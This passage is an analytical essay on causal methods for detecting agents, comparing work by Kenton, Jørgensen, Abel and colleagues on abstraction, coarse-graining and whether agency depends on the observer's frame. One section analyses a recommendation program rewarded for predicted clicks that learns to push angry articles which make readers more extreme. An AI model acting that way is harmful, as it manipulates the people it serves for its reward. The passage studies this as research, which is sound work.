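Kenton and colleagues suggested a broader model that keeps only the action, the state and the reward. In this model the flood changes the action from north to south, because the process that produces the action now includes the critic's work. The procedure finds one agent, whose goal is the reward. The state lies on the path from the agent's action to its goal, so the standard analysis gives the answer that people expect.

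They did not explain why this simplification was legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supplied a proof. They call a broad model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if changing the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change and making it in the broad model:

P(τ(V) after the change m) = P(V* after the change ω(m)).

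Here V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the broad ones, τ translates the values of variables, and ω translates changes to mechanisms. For the flood, the critic in the detailed model revises its prediction and the actor goes south for a reward of 5, while in the broad model a single agent goes south for the same reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree in general for the one-step actor and critic, and that the single agent's utility is the reward.

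The result depends on the critic correctly predicting the rewards of roads the actor does not take, but W measures only the prediction for the road taken. Suppose the flood has gone and north is worth 8 again, but the critic still predicts 3 for it. The actor goes south, the critic correctly predicts 5, and W is 0. Nothing then prompts either one to change, so the pair keeps collecting 5 when it could collect 8. In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues use, the critic has to predict the reward for each action the actor may take. A real system that had stopped exploring would be a poorer match for the broad model.

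The broad model also has no variable for the critic. If an intruder altered the critic so that it predicted 9 for the south road, the van would go south, and the broad model would show a reward-seeker choosing the worse road for no reason. Someone worried about interference with the critic therefore needs the detailed model, though the broad one is enough for interference with the roads.

### Agents the procedure merges or misses

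In the actor's case, one agent and two agents are both accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. Kenton and colleagues also describe a case, the assistance game, where they think the procedure gives the wrong answer. In this model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under another name, a person and a robot share one utility. The person knows what she wants, but the robot has to work it out from what she does.

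Suppose a person wants tea. She takes out a teapot, a robot sees this and boils water, she chooses a cup, and the robot pours. All four decisions affect whether she gets the right drink. If an experimenter changes what makes a drink right, all four decision rules may change. The terminal arrows all start from the same variable, and the procedure assigns decisions that share a goal to the same agent, so it finds a single agent made up of the person and the robot.

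This breaks the assumption that separate agents have separate goals. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows between the mechanisms are correct and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest that a later version could require sufficient recall, meaning that no agent's own decision rules depend on one another in a circle. The person's best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on which signals she gives. If they were one agent, its rules would form such a circle, so the condition would separate them. That seems a sensible fix, because a single agent that knew it wanted tea when it took out the teapot would not have to guess a minute later what it wanted.

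The same grouping rule can produce a worse mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues mention two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If a modeller includes only each agent's decision and the number of bicycles, both decision rules respond to that number as a goal, so the procedure of Kenton and colleagues would classify the two opponents as one agent. She could add a variable for how satisfied each agent is, but then one variable would determine another logically rather than causally, which the method does not allow. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by treating a utility as a function that an agent applies to the variables, rather than as a variable itself.

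The procedure can also miss an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which one agent's choice affects only the other's utility, while the other's choice affects both. For example, suppose a shopkeeper prosecutes thieves, which costs him nothing and recovers nothing. Prosecution hurts the thief, and the thief's decision to steal affects the shopkeeper's stock. The shopkeeper prosecutes to deter theft, but this works only because thieves know his rule. No arrow leads from a particular prosecution to his stock, so the procedure identifies the thief as an agent and treats the prosecution as chance. If the modeller adds next month's thefts, which depend on whether thieves heard about this month's prosecution, a path leads from the shopkeeper's decision to his stock, and the procedure should identify him as an agent too.

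### A reader's opinions and the predicted clicks

The program rewarded for clicks predicted from a reader's original opinions raises a different problem, because its diagram can mislead even when it includes all the ordinary variables. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the recommendation influences the reader's later opinions, but those opinions do not influence the predicted clicks.

Suppose engineers fit the predictions to records of past readers with moderate opinions. Those who received angry articles became more extreme and clicked 10 times a week, while those who received calm articles clicked 8 times. The model learns these numbers, and the program recommends angry articles. Now suppose readers had never changed their minds, and moderate readers who received angry articles found them tiresome and clicked 5 times a week. The model would learn 5 and 8, and the program would recommend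 calm articles.

The arrows between the ordinary variables are the same in both cases. The two cases differ only when the modeller draws the mechanisms. An arrow then runs from the way readers' opinions change to the way the model predicts clicks, and another runs from the way the model predicts clicks to the program's policy.

It is less clear that the program is trying to change a particular reader's mind. It would recommend the same angry articles to a moderate reader whose opinions never changed, and if her opinions did change, that would not increase the program's reward. So the original diagram is right about the reward from one reader, but it predicts poorly what will happen to her, because the program's recommendations are suited to a world in which angry articles change people.

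### Whether agency survives a coarser model

In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton suggested merging variables to speed up the procedure, which is very slow when a model has many of them. He expected the number of agents and the labels on the variables to depend on this coarse-graining, but not whether the model contains any agency at all. He added that he had no results on the question. The preprint is more cautious, saying that the choice of coarse-graining "may have an impact on whether agents are discovered".

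Kenton was right that the choice of variables can change the number of agents and the labels. As variables are added or removed, the actor and critic go from two agents to one, and the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading exchange roles. The first part of his expectation holds up less well.

Any two of the thermometer's three variables are enough to reveal an agent. A modeller who keeps only one will find none, because the model has no other variable for a decision to influence. The same can happen with larger models. An engineer who recorded a program's recommendations, but nothing that happened to readers or clicks afterwards, would find no agent, however many recommendations she collected. The preprint's conditions for finding a decision require the model to include the goal or a variable between the decision and the goal, so a model can be too coarse to show any agency.

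Agency can also appear when a modeller removes a variable, as it did when she left out the lever network's record. Kenton's expectation is therefore wrong as a general claim, though it may be a good rule of thumb.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result about broad variables made up of detailed ones whose mechanisms never respond to anything. If the broad model is a faithful abstraction and does not lump together different values of such a variable's inputs, then the variable is not a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose behaviour differs in some circumstances.

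The condition about inputs matters because a coarse input variable can make a fixed rule appear to change. Suppose an automatic blind closes when sunlight reaches a fixed strength, and a modeller records only whether each day was sunny or cloudy. She finds that the blind closes on most sunny days in July but on few in January, because "sunny" covers both strong and weak light. The test for terminal arrows would still exclude the blind, because the pattern would remain if closing it made no difference to the room. That test did not exclude the lever network, which stopped responding when its pulls made no difference.

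Jørgensen and colleagues also tried to measure how well one agent can stand in for many. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizen i of country c has the utility

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is her country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d are her own preferences. The researchers reduced some citizens' liking for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. As a comparison, they predicted that nothing would change.

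| How the country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote, in which people pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens can therefore make up a country that behaves much like a single agent or one that does not, depending on the voting rule. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the outcome varies from draw to draw, and treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming no change. Jørgensen and colleagues present this simulation, which uses simple preferences, as an illustration. Still, it suggests asking how much predictive accuracy a modeller loses by replacing many agents with one, rather than whether agency survives coarse-graining.

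### A property of the system or of the observer

Abel and colleagues think that dependence on a frame goes much further than the choice of causal variables. They argue that an observer has to make a prior choice about each of the four conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' (2009) definition of agency: a boundary, a source of action, goals and adaptation.

They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as its best policy.

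The claim about goals rests on how easy they are to invent. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with anything a system does. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues count the choice of that principle as part of the frame. For adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

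They use Kenton and colleagues' causal procedure to determine whether something is the source of its actions. The procedure is meant to distinguish a bird, which is the source of its wingbeats, from a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, which is not the source of its fall. Since the procedure depends on the chosen variables, they conclude that in some cases it finds an agent under one reasonable choice and none under another.

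The thermometer example does not support such a strong claim. The labels move from one variable to another, but there is an agent in every version. The lever network is better evidence, because its agent disappears when the modeller adds the record. Abel and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that the verdict rests "entirely" on the choice of variables. After choosing the blueprint and the thermometer, the modeller still has to change the workshop's habits and see what the designer does. If he goes on writing "1.8", she finds no agent there.

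Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject this view in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so agency could not be an objective feature of anything. They instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system turns its input into output without using memory. A Class II system has internal states, so its response can depend on past inputs, but it combines them by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's activity. They propose that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

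These classes seem to depend on a frame too. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats under Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches something fully on or fully off, which also describes an on/off thermostat. Kagan and colleagues may mean a thermostat that remembers whether the heater is running, in which case the class depends on whether the modeller includes that memory. The line between Class II and Class III raises the same problem as the lever network. If a modeller counts a system's adjustable parameters as part of its internal state, a rule that changes becomes a fixed rule acting on a larger state.

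A property can depend on a frame and still be a fact about the system, which the objection also overlooks. Speed is an example. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 km an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 105 relative to the track, and both figures are facts about her. Agency could be like this, with "the factory's thermometer is a decision" true relative to one set of variables and "the blueprint is a decision" true relative to another. The comparison supports Abel and colleagues, but it also shows a gap in their argument. Physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined a frame mathematically. The translations that Jørgensen and colleagues use are a start on such a rule, but they work only for some pairs of models.

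Ryan Carey objected that an observer cannot tell from a physical system what counts as its policy, a problem that arises even earlier. He also questioned what the policy responds to, since an action cannot influence the policy that produced it. The policy must instead respond to a representation of the action's effects, as the designer responds to what he has heard about the customers' scale. Carey asked how accurate such a representation has to be to count.

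Everitt's reply, that repetition determines which variables are mechanisms, works well for the thermometer. If the factory makes a new batch every year, the designer's policy is how he fills in blueprints once his behavior has settled after a change, and nobody has to find a representation in his head. But the reply assumes a list of ordinary variables and a way of dividing time into rounds. In a factory, people already talk about blueprints and yearly batches. For an ant colony or a large computer system, the observer has to choose the variables and rounds herself, and Carey's first doubt then applies to her choice.

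### Rules for choosing the variables

Some choices of variables are better than others, whatever the purpose. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that represent things people care about and that somebody knows how to measure and change. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another.

These rules exclude many possible descriptions. Suppose a modeller films the mouse on the ice and replaces its choice and position with one variable for each point in the picture, recording whether the mouse covers that point. She can easily measure all of these variables, but she cannot make the mouse cover a point on the left while leaving the points on the right as they were, because the mouse cannot be in both squares at once. The experiments that the procedure needs therefore make no sense for these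 variables. The mouse's position does not have this problem, so she has a reason other than taste to prefer it.

The rules do not settle which of the three thermometer models to use, since all their variables can be measured and changed. Predictive usefulness narrows the choice further. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, mention it as one possible principle, and Jørgensen and colleagues base their account on it, counting a group as an agent when doing so predicts what the group does. This criterion counts against the model that omits the reading, which fails as soon as the customers change their scale. It also handles the example of the rock that wants to be a rock. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is an agent if its utility is constant, and that this claim produces no false predictions because it doesn't predict anything.

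Their definition of a non-trivial agent does not quite exclude these empty cases. It requires that the variable's behaviour change in some circumstances and be the best response to some utility. A valve that wears faster under high pressure meets both requirements if its utility is constant, so the test for terminal arrows is still needed to exclude it.

The most detailed model usually predicts best, but Jørgensen and colleagues give reasons for accepting a coarser one. The detailed system may be a black box, its equilibrium may take too long to compute, or the question may be about larger units, as when we ask how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy.

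So the purpose of the inquiry has to settle the rest, but a modeller still cannot leave out whatever she likes. For each variable or mechanism she omits, she can ask whether a change in it would alter the answer to her question. If she wants to know whether a recommendation program will push readers towards extreme views, she has to include how past readers changed, because those changes determine what the program recommends. She can leave out the critic when asking whether the delivery van will avoid floods, as long as nobody interferes with the critic.

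A customer who wants to know whether next year's thermometers will suit a country that has switched to Fahrenheit needs only the thermometer and the reading. If the batch arrives with marks still 1.8 mm apart, the factory's manager also needs the blueprint to find out why. If the blueprint reads "1.0", she should talk to the workshop, and if it reads "1.8", to the designer.
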